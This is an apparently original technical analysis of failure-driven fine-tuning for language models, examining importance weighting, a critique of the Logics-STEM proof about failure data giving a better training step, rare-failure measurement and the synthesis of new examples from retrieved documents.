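The density ratio covers the response as well as the question. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), it splits into two factors:

P*(x, y) / P0(x, y) = [P*(x) / P0(x)] · [P*(y | x) / P0(y | x)]

If the training data and the target differ only in their mix of questions, the second factor is 1 and one weight per question is enough. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A difference in how the questions are answered is conditional shift, and weights on questions can't correct it.

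Suppose the questions already match the target, but only 20% of the training responses show their working, compared with 90% in the target. The ratio for every question is 1. The correct weights are 4.5 for a response that shows its working and 0.125 for one that doesn't, so two responses to the same question can need different weights. The failure weight w(x) depends only on the question, so it gives both responses the same weight.

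Xu and colleagues treat conditional shift as a separate problem and rely on the prompts and filters for their new examples to partly reduce it. Their procedure may also add to it. The teacher model Qwen3-235B wrote the first-stage responses and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the second-stage examples, so the style of the responses changes along with the questions. They also kept first-stage responses that disagreed with the answer key, because removing them made the model worse. This fits poorly with a theory in which training works by approaching an ideal distribution of good responses, although some of the responses that disagreed with the key may have been right.

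The joint ratio handles both kinds of shift in principle, but it is impractical for long responses because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the square of each token's ratio averages just 1.01, and the tokens are independent, the squared ratio for a 1,000-token response averages 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. About 21,000 weighted responses would then provide as much information as one sample from the target.

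### What training on failures minimises

Putting the definition of Q_fail into an expected loss gives

E_Qfail[loss] = Σ Q(x) · w(x) · loss(x) / E_Q[w] = E_Q[w · loss] / E_Q[w]

where loss(x) is the average loss on good responses to question x. With binary weights, this is the average loss on the failed questions alone. If f is the failure rate, the loss over the whole test distribution is

E_Q[loss] = f · (average loss on failures) + (1 − f) · (average loss on successes)

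Training on Q_fail lowers the average in the first term. That amounts to lowering the target loss only if Q matches P* and the successes contribute nothing. (The constant f makes no difference to which parameters are best.)

In supervised fine-tuning, questions the model answers correctly usually still contribute much of the total loss, because the model can answer correctly and still have a high loss on the teacher's response. If the model fails 15% of questions and their average loss is twice that of the others, the questions it answers correctly still account for 74% of the total loss.

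If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the successes contribute nothing to it, but only when the model is tested. The importance weights then stay fixed while the model changes. If training causes the model to get an old success wrong, the loss on Q_fail doesn't include the error, because that question has a weight of zero.

Reweighting Q_fail can't repair this. Recovering Q from Q_fail would require weighting each question by Q/Q_fail = E_Q[w]/w(x), which is undefined for every success because w(x) = 0. The successes are missing from the data, just as geometry was when the training set had none. Replay puts some of them back, which is a good reason to use it regardless of the rest of the argument.

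### Easy, medium and hard questions

An example with three groups of questions shows how far Q_fail can be from the target. Assume that Q matches P* exactly, so a bad test set can't be the cause of the gap.

| Group | Share of P0 | Share of Q (the target) | Failure rate | Share of Q_fail | Correct weight, Q/P0 | Implied weight, Q_fail/P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 5% | 28% | 0.89 | 0.31 |
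| Medium | 9% | 15% | 40% | 41% | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 90% | 31% | 5 | 31 |

The overall failure rate is 14.5%. Hard questions account for 4.5 of those points, so they make up 31% of Q_fail, six times their share of the target. Failure sampling moves all three groups' shares in the right direction, since the training data have too many easy questions and too few of the others, but it overshoots badly. Matching the target would require moving 10% of the questions in P0 to a different group, compared with 52% of those in Q_fail.

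The failure rates cause the overshoot, whether or not there is a mismatch to correct. If the first-stage data had matched the target perfectly and the model had the same failure rates, Q_fail would still be 28% easy, 41% medium and 31% hard. Training on it would move the data away from the target.

A small share of failure data has the effect Xu and colleagues describe. If 16% of the second-stage data come from Q_fail and the rest from P0, the mix is 80% easy, 14% medium and 6% hard, almost exactly the target. Adding failure data leaves the mix closer to the target than P0 was if the share is below 32%, and further away if it is above. An even split gives 59% easy, 25% medium and 16% hard, which is 21 points off the target. Xu and colleagues got their best results from second-stage fine-tuning with a roughly even split.

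They could reply that the model has also seen the first-stage data. Over both stages, their failure-based examples make up only about 1.5% of the total, which would barely change the mix in this example. Neither way of counting is clearly right, because later training tends to have more influence than earlier training, and nobody has a formula for how much more. The three groups also don't account for what happens when a teacher writes new questions from old failures.

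Failure data that overshoot the target distribution might still help if, as the theorem in Logics-STEM assumes, the model has more left to learn from them. That assumption is about learning rather than matching distributions, and it has limits. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares subsets of reinforcement learning questions, sorted by how often the model solves them. Easy and medium questions together gave the best results, better than the full dataset with the hard ones included. Questions that the model could solve within a limited number of attempts helped more than those it kept failing. If the model keeps failing the questions in the hard group, giving that group 31% of the data would be a waste under RLVR, although in supervised fine-tuning a teacher's solution could still help.

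The example also shows how the fixed weights can mislead. Suppose the second stage lowers the failure rate on hard questions from 90% to 70% but raises it on easy ones from 5% to 8%. The change on hard questions lowers the overall failure rate by 1 point and the change on easy ones raises it by 2.4 points, so the overall rate rises from 14.5% to 15.9%. A developer who retested only the questions the model had failed before would see the improvement but miss the new failures.

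### Measuring rare failures

People who measure rare failures also sample mostly from failures, but they correct for it afterwards. If a model fails once in 100,000 attempts, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that random testing needs about 10 million attempts to get the standard error down to a tenth of the failure rate. It is cheaper to choose questions on which the model will probably fail and weight the results. If S is the distribution used for sampling, the estimated failure rate under Q is the average of

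w(x) · Q(x) / S(x)

over questions x from S. On average this is right for any S that gives some probability to every question the model can fail. The choice of S affects only how many samples it takes.

Suppose a tester picks 1,000 questions from the three groups in the proportions of Q_fail. The model fails about 46% of them. Weighting each easy failure by 2.9, each medium one by 0.36 and each hard one by 0.16 corrects the estimate to the true failure rate of 14.5%.

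Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the S that makes the estimate least noisy. In terms of the pass rate p(x), it is

S*(x) ∝ Q(x) · √(1 − p(x))

If the model either always fails a question or always passes it, the square root changes nothing, and S* is exactly Q_fail. Every sample is then a failure with the same weight, so the estimate has no variance at all. (This is less useful than it sounds, because the weight is the failure rate that the tester wants to find.)

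If failures are partly luck, the best sampling distribution, S*, is less concentrated on failures than Q_fail is. For example, if every question in a group has the same pass rate, S* is 55.7% easy, 29.5% medium and 14.8% hard. Sampling from it cuts the variance by a third compared with sampling from Q, while sampling from Q_fail wouldn't cut it at all. So even for measurement, where the correction makes it safe to concentrate on failures, Q_fail is the best choice only when the model fails the same questions consistently.

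Predicting where a model will fail can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to find a failure. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and it typically fell about once in 110,000 random episodes. When they used data from earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict which starting positions would cause a fall, they needed about 33 episodes to find one.

Kim and colleagues applied the idea to language models, using school mathematics problems in which they could vary the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily around particular values. On one template about juggling balls, the question contained the fraction 2/7 in 82% of the open model gpt-oss-20b's failures. They took a majority vote over several attempts to filter out much of the random error, and learned a sampling distribution that favours the values that led to failures. In the best case, this method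 needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. They also found that two models with over 99.9% accuracy on the same template had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

They also included some samples from the original distribution, Q, a safeguard that Hesterberg (1995) introduced in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. If a share λ of the samples comes from Q, no weight Q/S can exceed 1/λ. With a share of 10%, for example, the largest possible weight is 10. Replay does something similar for training, but it mixes in P0 instead of Q, so it doesn't guarantee a bound on the weights of questions that P0 lacks.

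Overlapping support still matters. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated how often fine-tuned models write certain kinds of faulty code. To collect enough failures, they altered the model's token probabilities to more than undo the effect of fine-tuning, then reweighted the failures to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate. On short expressions, where the fault takes a single form, reweighting was more accurate than their alternative, which extrapolates from the altered model's failure rate. On longer functions, the altered model didn't always reproduce every form of the fault, and the reweighted estimates were sometimes far off.

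Developers who train on failures leave out the factor Q/S, just as they leave out the correction in prioritized replay. If they included Q/S, hard questions would again count for 5% of the average gradient, however many were in the data, and the only remaining benefit would be a less noisy gradient.

### Whether weights change what a large network learns

Weights on training examples also may not have a lasting effect in a network that can fit every example. Once the network's error on an example is zero, the weighted error is zero too, even with a weight of 256. Weights do have a lasting effect in a small model that can't fit every example. For instance, a straight line through curved data has to miss some points, and the weights determine which ones.

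Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog", but the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models trained with the same class weights from different random starting points. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, while dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not.

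Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theory for these results, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended it to weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) In the simplest case, a linear model with more parameters than examples, each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one such combination fits all the examples exactly. Training therefore reaches the same solution whatever the weights, although they affect the steps it takes to get there. Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks. They also showed that regularisation makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training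 data.

These results are weaker evidence against failure-driven training than they seem, because the proofs require every weight to stay above zero and the binary failure weight is sometimes zero. Giving an example zero weight effectively removes it from the dataset, and removing data does change the final model. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network's predictions shifted and stayed shifted, even when the remaining examples were weighted to restore the balance. A second stage that adds newly written questions also changes the data. The results apply more directly to Just Train Twice, which copies each error λ times, because copying an example acts like increasing its weight.

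The proofs also assume that training continues until the model fits almost all of the training data, but fine-tuning usually stops much earlier. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Models trained with extreme importance weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while people normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. Xu and colleagues used three passes for second-stage fine-tuning in Logics-STEM.

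Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain what happens before the effect of weighting fades. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly the distinction shows up in the data. That strength grows with the square root of the number of examples, so a distinction with a tenth as many examples takes about three times as long to learn. Weights can remove this delay, but training eventually reaches the same solution with or without them.

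Importance weights should also matter when developers train only a small part of the network. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how best to set these weights when retraining only the last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example.

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from a method that does the opposite of failure weighting. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, gave each fine-tuning example the weight

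exp(−loss / τ)

where the loss is that of the model before fine-tuning and τ is the median loss over the dataset. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with twice the median loss gets 0.14. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a mathematics dataset. Compared with standard fine-tuning, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was 0.8% lower, but the model kept 5.4% more of its accuracy on general tasks from before.

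So weights do change what a language model learns in a normal fine-tuning run. In this case, favouring the examples the model already handled well slightly reduced its performance on the new task but preserved more of its old abilities. Sanyal and colleagues argue that giving more weight to high-loss examples would instead be "very conducive to forgetting".

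## The proof that failure data give a better training step

Besides the importance-weighting identity, Xu and colleagues give a proof in an appendix to Logics-STEM. It is meant to show that taking the next training step on a mixture of first-stage data and new examples written from failures lowers the target loss at least as much as taking it on first-stage data alone.

For a small gradient step, from θ to θ − ηg, the target loss falls by about

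η · ⟨∇L*, g⟩

where g is the average gradient on the training data and ∇L* is the gradient of the target loss. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It equals the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a step helps more if g is longer or points more nearly in the direction of ∇L*.

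### The proof, line by line

Write P_syn for the distribution of the new examples. The second stage trains on

P1 = λ · P0 + (1 − λ) · P_syn

where λ is the share of first-stage data. The theorem assumes that Q is close to P* and that the average gradients under P0 and P1, written ∇L0 and ∇L1, have the same length. It concludes that ⟨∇L*, ∇L1⟩ is at least as large as ⟨∇L*, ∇L0⟩, and that for a small enough learning rate a step on P1 leaves the target loss no higher than a step on P0.

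The proof first splits all questions into a success region S, where the failure weight is 0, and a failure region F, where it is 1. Xu and colleagues assume that the model has converged on S, so the average gradient there is close to zero. Only the failures then contribute to the target gradient:

∇L* ≈ P*(F) · v*

Here P*(F) is the share of the target that the model fails, and v* is the average gradient of the loss on those failures. A small step against v* lowers the average loss on them.

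They treat the first-stage data the same way. If the model still fails a share ε of it, then

∇L0 ≈ ε · v*

This line reuses v*, so it assumes that failures in the training data need the same repair, on average, as failures in the target. The proof therefore describes the whole mismatch between P0 and P* with two numbers, ε and P*(F).

The new examples have their own average gradient, v_syn. Xu and colleagues assume that it overlaps with v* by at least a similarity factor α:

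⟨v_syn, v*⟩ ≥ α · ‖v*‖²

where ‖v*‖ is the length of v*. If α is 1, the new examples push along v* as strongly as real failures do. If the search finds irrelevant documents or the teacher writes wrong solutions, α can be zero or negative, and they acknowledge that the method then fails.

Substituting these into the two inner products gives

⟨∇L*, ∇L0⟩ ≈ ε · P*(F) · ‖v*‖²

⟨∇L*, ∇L1⟩ ≳ [λε + (1 − λ)α] · P*(F) · ‖v*‖²

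The second is at least as large as the first whenever α ≥ ε. Xu and colleagues expect α to be close to 1 and ε below 0.1, so the condition looks easy to meet.

The last part turns inner products into losses. Suppose the gradient of the target loss never changes faster than some constant rate c. A standard result, the descent lemma, then gives

L*(θ − ηg) ≤ L*(θ) − η · ⟨∇L*, g⟩ + (cη²/2) · ‖g‖²

If two gradients have the same length, the last term is the same for both, so the gradient with the larger inner product has the smaller bound.

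The condition α ≥ ε is a weak requirement on the new examples. If ε is 0.05 and v_syn is as long as v*, an α of 0.06 is enough, and v_syn can then be 87 degrees away from v*. When α is larger than ε, the expression in square brackets is largest at λ = 0, which means training on failure data alone, without replay. Xu and colleagues' own model got worse when they trained it this way.

Correct solutions don't guarantee a high α either. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four teacher models attempt the same 8,100 command-line tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on each teacher's successful solutions. The student scored 15.5% on a separate benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher and 20.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Even when trained on 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2, it scored 16.1%.

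### Gradients of equal length

There seems to be no published criticism or corrected version of this proof, so the objections and worked examples below are new.

Suppose the model has only two parameters and v* is (1, 0). The model fails on 30% of the target and 5% of the first-stage data, so the target gradient is (0.3, 0) and the first-stage gradient is (0.05, 0). The new examples have an average gradient of (0.8, 0.6), which has the same length as v* and points 37 degrees away from it. Then α is 0.8, which is sixteen times ε. An equal mix of first-stage data and new examples has a gradient of (0.425, 0.3).

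| | First-stage data | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | (0.05, 0) | (0.425, 0.3) |
| Inner product with the target gradient | 0.015 | 0.1275 |
| Length | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Inner product after scaling to length 1 | 0.30 | 0.245 |

The mix looks 8.5 times better until both gradients have the same length, as the theorem requires. Then the first-stage data are better.

In the proof, ∇L0 and ∇L* are both multiples of v*, so they point in the same direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a vector of a given length has the largest possible inner product with ∇L* when it points in the same direction as ∇L*. The mix can therefore at best tie with the first-stage data, and only if the two have identical gradients.

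The assumptions also contradict each other. If α is larger than ε, the component of ∇L1 along v* is longer than ∇L0, so the two gradients can't have equal lengths.

If we drop the equal-length assumption, the theorem becomes true for small enough steps, but the mix may then do better only because its gradient is longer. A developer could get the same progress from the first-stage data by multiplying the learning rate by 8.5. Gradient length also matters little under Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so doubling every gradient would hardly change the steps.

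### Gradients on questions the model gets right

The first-stage data do so well in this example because the proof assumes that the average gradient on successes is zero. This assumption is often wrong in supervised fine-tuning, because a model that gets the right answer with a different solution can still have a high loss on the teacher's solution.

Loss and accuracy can rise together. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on competition mathematics. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, its loss on held-out reference solutions rose from 0.44 to 0.98, while its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 62.4%. Some of the extra loss may come from overconfidence on questions the model still got wrong, but its loss did not reliably track its errors.

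The loss alone does not determine the size of the gradient. According to *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), the gradient is especially large when the model is confident in a different token from the one in the reference solution. For example, a reference token with a probability of 0.02 has a loss of 3.9 however the remaining probability is distributed. But the gradient at the model's output is about 1.4 times as large when one other token has a probability of 0.95 as when 49 others have 0.02 each. If a student has its own reliable way of solving a problem, a teacher's solution will probably contain many tokens that produce these larger gradients.

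Training on successes can improve a model, which could not happen if they had no gradient. In *Beyond Correctness*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 616 correct solutions to problems it could already solve. The model then solved 40.6% of 106 held-out problems that it had failed before. It solved 45.3% after training on correct solutions to problems that it had failed at first but solved with further attempts, and 31.1% after training on randomly chosen correct solutions.

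The ranking is uncertain. Even training on wrong solutions raised the figure to 29.2%, and on another 106 failures, training on already-solved problems did worse than training on random ones (30.2% against 34.9%). But training on successes clearly changed the model.

Suppose, then, that the average gradient on successes is at right angles to both v* and v_syn and is the same in the first-stage data and the target. The other numbers are unchanged. The table gives the cosine of the angle between each gradient and the new target gradient, so 1 means the two point in the same direction.

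| Length of the success gradient (v* has length 1) | First-stage data | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

When the success gradient is 0.1 or 0.2, the mix gives a step in a better direction than the first-stage data does. Successes make up 95% of the first-stage data but only 70% of the target, so even a small success gradient turns the first-stage step well away from the failure gradient. When the success gradient is large, it also makes up a large part of the target gradient, and the mix gives it too little weight.

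So the theorem's conclusion can hold only when its main assumption is false by a certain amount. Xu and colleagues don't report gradient measurements, so it's hard to tell which row is closest to a real second stage.

### One step out of thousands

The descent lemma gives an upper limit on the loss after each step, but the step with the lower limit doesn't always reach the lower loss. Take the loss ½x² + 0.9y at the point x = 1, y = 0. Its gradient there is (1, 0.9) and the constant c is 1, so the lemma in Logics-STEM allows any learning rate up to 1. At a learning rate of 1, a step against (1, 0) lowers the loss by 0.5, and a step against (0, 1) lowers it by 0.9. The first step has the lower limit because its direction has the larger inner product with the gradient, 1 against 0.9. It lowers the loss less because the loss curves upwards along x, which halves the reduction.

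In this example, the data with the larger inner product give the better training step only if the learning rate is below 0.2. The main theorem requires a "sufficiently small" learning rate, which avoids the problem at least when one inner product is strictly larger, but it gives no way to tell how small is small enough.

The theorem also covers only one training step, while real training takes many. Xu and colleagues' best mixture for second-stage fine-tuning had about 64,000 examples, and three passes in batches of 64 come to about 3,000 steps. As the model changes, it starts to solve some problems it had failed and may start to fail others it had solved, so v* and α change too, while the new examples stay the same.

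### Signal and noise

A better argument for failure data starts from the fact that a gradient estimated from a small batch is noisy.

Suppose the success gradient in the two-dimensional example is zero on average, and each example's gradient also has random noise spread over many further dimensions. The noise has a typical length of 1, the same length as v*. Averaging over a batch of 64 reduces it to 0.125. The useful part of the first-stage gradient has length 0.05, less than half that of the remaining noise, while the useful part of the mix's gradient has length 0.425, or 3.4 times that of the noise.

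Only more examples per step can close this gap, since raising the learning rate magnifies the noise as well. Noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so matching the mix with first-stage data takes 8.5² ≈ 72 times as many examples per step, or about 4,600 instead of 64.

The factor of 72 depends on the noise being equal in the first-stage data and the new data. In the proof, successes have a gradient of zero on average, but individual successes can still add noise. If they added none, the noise in the first-stage data would be much lower and the factor would fall to about 7. New examples could also be noisier than old ones, which would reduce the factor further.

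Larger batches don't remove the mix's systematic error, a component of 0.3 at right angles to v*. Counting both this error and the noise, the typical cosine with the target gradient at a batch size of 64 is 0.37 for the first-stage data and 0.79 for the mix. The two cosines are equal at about 790 examples per step, and with larger batches the first-stage data give the better direction. If the noise vector were ten times as long, they would be equal at about 79,000. So failure data can give a better step when batches are small and gradients are noisy, as is usual in fine-tuning.

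This is a claim about the ratio of signal to noise, and a large gradient can be mostly noise. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, write the gradient of example j as

g_j = a_j · μ + ξ_j

where μ is the average gradient over the training distribution, a_j is how strongly the example pushes along it, and ξ_j is noise with a typical length of s_j. They prove that the best weight for each example is proportional to a_j / s_j². An example with twice the signal and four times the noise of another should therefore get an eighth of its weight.

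They tested several ways of choosing 64 of every 128 examples while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks. Average accuracy was 52.6% with a random half and 52.8% with the half that had the highest loss, both below the 54.2% from using the whole batch. Their method, which favours examples whose gradients agree with the rest of the batch, reached 56.5%. When they replaced 20% of the responses with responses to other questions, the mismatched examples made up 43.6% of those chosen for high loss and 3.6% of those chosen by their method.

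This is evidence against treating high loss as a sign of useful data, but it doesn't settle whether failure-driven training works. Chen and colleagues compare each example with the training data, so their method can't detect what the target needs but the training data lack. In a pool of four datasets, it gave too little weight to the smallest. A failure on a well-chosen test set provides information about the target that the batch doesn't. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) also scores examples by a signal-to-noise ratio, which it estimates by training five small add-on modules.

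Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that covers a whole run of T steps, up to a constant that depends on the optimiser:

average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ 4(f_start − f_min) / (ηT) + 3 · (average squared error of the steps)

where f is the loss that training should lower, and the error of a step is the distance between the gradient it uses and the true gradient of f. With the target loss as f, the error would include both the noise in a batch and the systematic error of the new examples. A proof along these lines would suit failure-driven training better than a comparison of two average gradients. To use it, someone would have to show that failure data make the total error smaller.

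### Importance sampling for gradients

Researchers have long reduced noise by picking some training examples more often than others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm* (2013) proved convergence results for this kind of training. In the standard method, the computer picks example i of n with probability p_i and multiplies its gradient by 1/(n·p_i). The average update is then

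Σ p_i · g_i / (n·p_i) = (1/n) · Σ g_i

which is the ordinary gradient, whatever the probabilities are. As Alain, Lamb and colleagues (2015), in *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling*, explain, the noise is lowest when p_i is proportional to the length of g_i.

Suppose 5 examples in 100 have gradients of length 1 and the other 95 have gradients of length 0.1. Under the best probabilities, the five long ones get 34% of the picks, 6.9 times their usual share. When the method picks one of them, it divides the gradient by 6.9. The mean squared length of an update falls from 0.060 to 0.021, and the average update stays the same.

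Failure-driven training leaves out this division, as well as the correction used in prioritized replay. For newly written examples the division isn't possible, because nobody knows how probable they were under P0.

*Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2014) notes that finding the best probabilities requires computing a gradient for every example at every step. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) says this is too much computation for deep networks. Practical methods therefore estimate gradient lengths from something easier to compute, such as the loss, and their benefit depends on how good the estimate is. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) proposes a way to measure that benefit during training.

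In reinforcement learning, a good estimate of gradient length takes almost no extra computation. GRPO multiplies the gradient of each attempt by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at that question, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If the model solves a question 90% of the time, a right answer has an advantage of about 0.33 and a wrong one about −3. At a pass rate of 10%, a right answer has an advantage of about 3 and a wrong one about −0.33. So the longest gradients tend to come from surprising results, and a wrong answer to a question the model nearly always fails has a short gradient.

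In *Cost-Aware Learning*, Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026) found that the size of an attempt's advantage was almost perfectly correlated with the norm of its gradient. They sampled attempts in proportion to the size of the advantage divided by the square root of the attempt's length in tokens, and corrected for the uneven sampling. With Qwen3-8B, this method matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy while using 51% fewer tokens in the gradient computation.

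These results are relevant to a proof that Xu and colleagues omit. They extend their theorem to RLVR and say the proof is almost the same as the one for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning proof assumes that the gradient comes from failures, but under GRPO, questions the model never solves contribute no gradient.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) analyses a version of GRPO that samples each question in proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards, √(p(1 − p)), and rescales the gradient to keep it aligned with the full gradient. That standard deviation is the square root of Fatemi's priority, so this version also favours questions the model solves half the time and skips those it never solves.

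## From failed questions to new training examples

The simplest way to train on failures would be to repeat the first-stage examples that most resemble them. But repetition, like importance weighting, can't add anything missing from the first-stage data, such as a theorem that no example uses. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* describes the same limit for documents, where choosing differently among existing pages can't add table structures or writing styles that those pages lack.

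Training on the failed questions could introduce the theorem, but there may be only a few hundred of them, and developers could no longer use them for testing. Developers therefore write new questions, which widens the support of the training data. In the mixture λ · P0 + (1 − λ) · P_syn, a topic with zero probability under P0 gets (1 − λ) times its probability under P_syn. If half of the second-stage data are new and 2% of the new examples use the theorem, it appears in 1% of the second-stage data.

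This helps only if the new examples contain what the model was missing, and a wrong answer alone doesn't reveal what that was.

### How Logics-STEM writes its examples

Xu and colleagues took the missing knowledge from outside documents. They assembled a private collection of academic papers, textbooks, monographs and technical reports, and used automatic filters to keep those that were fluent, informative and clearly about one subject.

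To match failures with documents, they use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity s(x, d) between a failed question x and a document d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities of retrieving each document:

K(d | x) = exp(s(x, d) / τ) / Σ_d′ exp(s(x, d′) / τ)

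The sum runs over all documents d′, and a lower temperature τ gives the closest documents more of the probability. If three documents have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, their probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4% at a temperature of 0.1, and 38%, 34% and 28% at a temperature of 1.

In practice, Xu and colleagues keep the 30 most similar documents for each failed question, and DeepSeek-R1 writes two question-answer pairs from each document. All 30 documents therefore supply the same number of pairs, regardless of how similar they are to the question, and the temperature seems to play no part. Each failed question produces at most 60 new examples, so the 34,000 examples in their fine-tuning experiments must have come from at least about 570 failures.

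DeepSeek-R1 writes each new question together with an answer, then receives the question alone and answers it again. If the two answers match, the question and answer go into the training data. If they don't, Xu and colleagues collect more answers and add the question with the most common one as a "hard example". The second attempt should also expose questions that make no sense without the document.

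Filtering by agreement removes random mistakes much better than consistent ones. Suppose the teacher is always right on 80% of its questions and always gives the same wrong answer on 10%. On the last 10%, it is right half the time, and its wrong answers vary. Before filtering, 15% of its answers are wrong. If the teacher answers each question twice and only matching answers are kept, 11% of those are still wrong, all of them consistent mistakes. A majority vote over more answers would fix most of the varying answers but keep the consistent mistakes.

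The whole procedure gives the distribution

P_syn(x′, y′) = Σₓ Q_fail(x) · Σ_d K(d | x) · G(x′, y′ | d)

where G is the distribution of question-answer pairs that the teacher writes from document d and the filter accepts. To draw an example, one picks a failed question, then a related document, then a pair written from that document.

Each factor in the formula depends on an assumption. Q_fail must contain real failures on questions that matter for the target. K must find documents that contain the knowledge the model lacked, so the collection must include such documents. G must produce questions that require this knowledge, along with correct answers. If 80% of the failures are real, 60% of the documents are relevant, 70% of the questions use the relevant part and 95% of the answers are right, and these rates are independent, only 32% of the new examples meet all four conditions. The other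 68% would lower α, the similarity factor in the proof.

The failed question affects the new examples only through the choice of documents. As in LLM2LLM, the teacher doesn't receive the student's wrong answer, so it can't distinguish an error caused by a missing formula from an arithmetic mistake.

### From 34,000 to 150,000 examples

Xu and colleagues also tried loosening the relevance threshold so that more documents matched each failure. This raised the number of new examples from 34,000 to 150,000. If each document still produced two examples, about 130 documents matched each failure instead of 30. They mixed the larger set with 150,000 first-stage examples and the smaller set with 30,000.

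The results below include BeyondAIME and HMMT, two sets of competition mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Before the second stage | 34,000 new examples | 150,000 new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 90.4% | 91.9% | 89.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| BeyondAIME | 100 | 61.3% | 62.7% | 64.4% |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 71.5% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
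| MATH-500 | 500 | 98.9% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Average of the six | | 80.1% | 80.7% | 80.6% |

Xu and colleagues list this among their unsuccessful attempts. They suggest that the extra documents were less closely related to the failures, so adding data stopped helping. They report gains on BeyondAIME and GPQA-Diamond and drops on all the other benchmarks, which overstates the losses. AIME 2025 was unchanged from the smaller run, and MATH-500 rose slightly. The two drops were on benchmarks with only 30 questions each. Across all 888 questions, the larger run answered about 5 more correctly.

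The larger set was probably not worse, but it had more than four times as many new examples and brought no clear improvement. The experiment can't show whether weaker relevance was the reason, because replay also grew fivefold and training steps rose from about 3,000 to 14,000. A cleaner test would keep the set at 34,000 examples but use ones written from lower-ranked documents, such as those ranked 101 to 130 for each failure.

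Another of their experiments casts some doubt on the relevance explanation. They made one set of examples from failures on science questions and another from failures on mathematics questions, and used each for reinforcement learning. The model trained on the science set did better on two mathematics tests, scoring 74.8% on HMMT and 87.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.4% and 86.0% for the model trained on the mathematics set. If close relevance to the failures were what mattered, the mathematics set should have helped more. Xu and colleagues think science questions exercise kinds of reasoning that transfer better to other subjects. However, the difference on HMMT is only 1.3 questions out of 30, and the two sets may have differed in size or difficulty.

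### Similar questions and missing skills

He and colleagues tested retrieval by similarity more directly in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, comparing it with a method that identifies which skill the student lacked. They used MATH, a dataset of competition problems with 7,500 training questions and 5,000 test questions. They randomly split the test questions, using 1,000 to find failures and 4,000 to measure results, and took or adapted all their training examples from the training questions.

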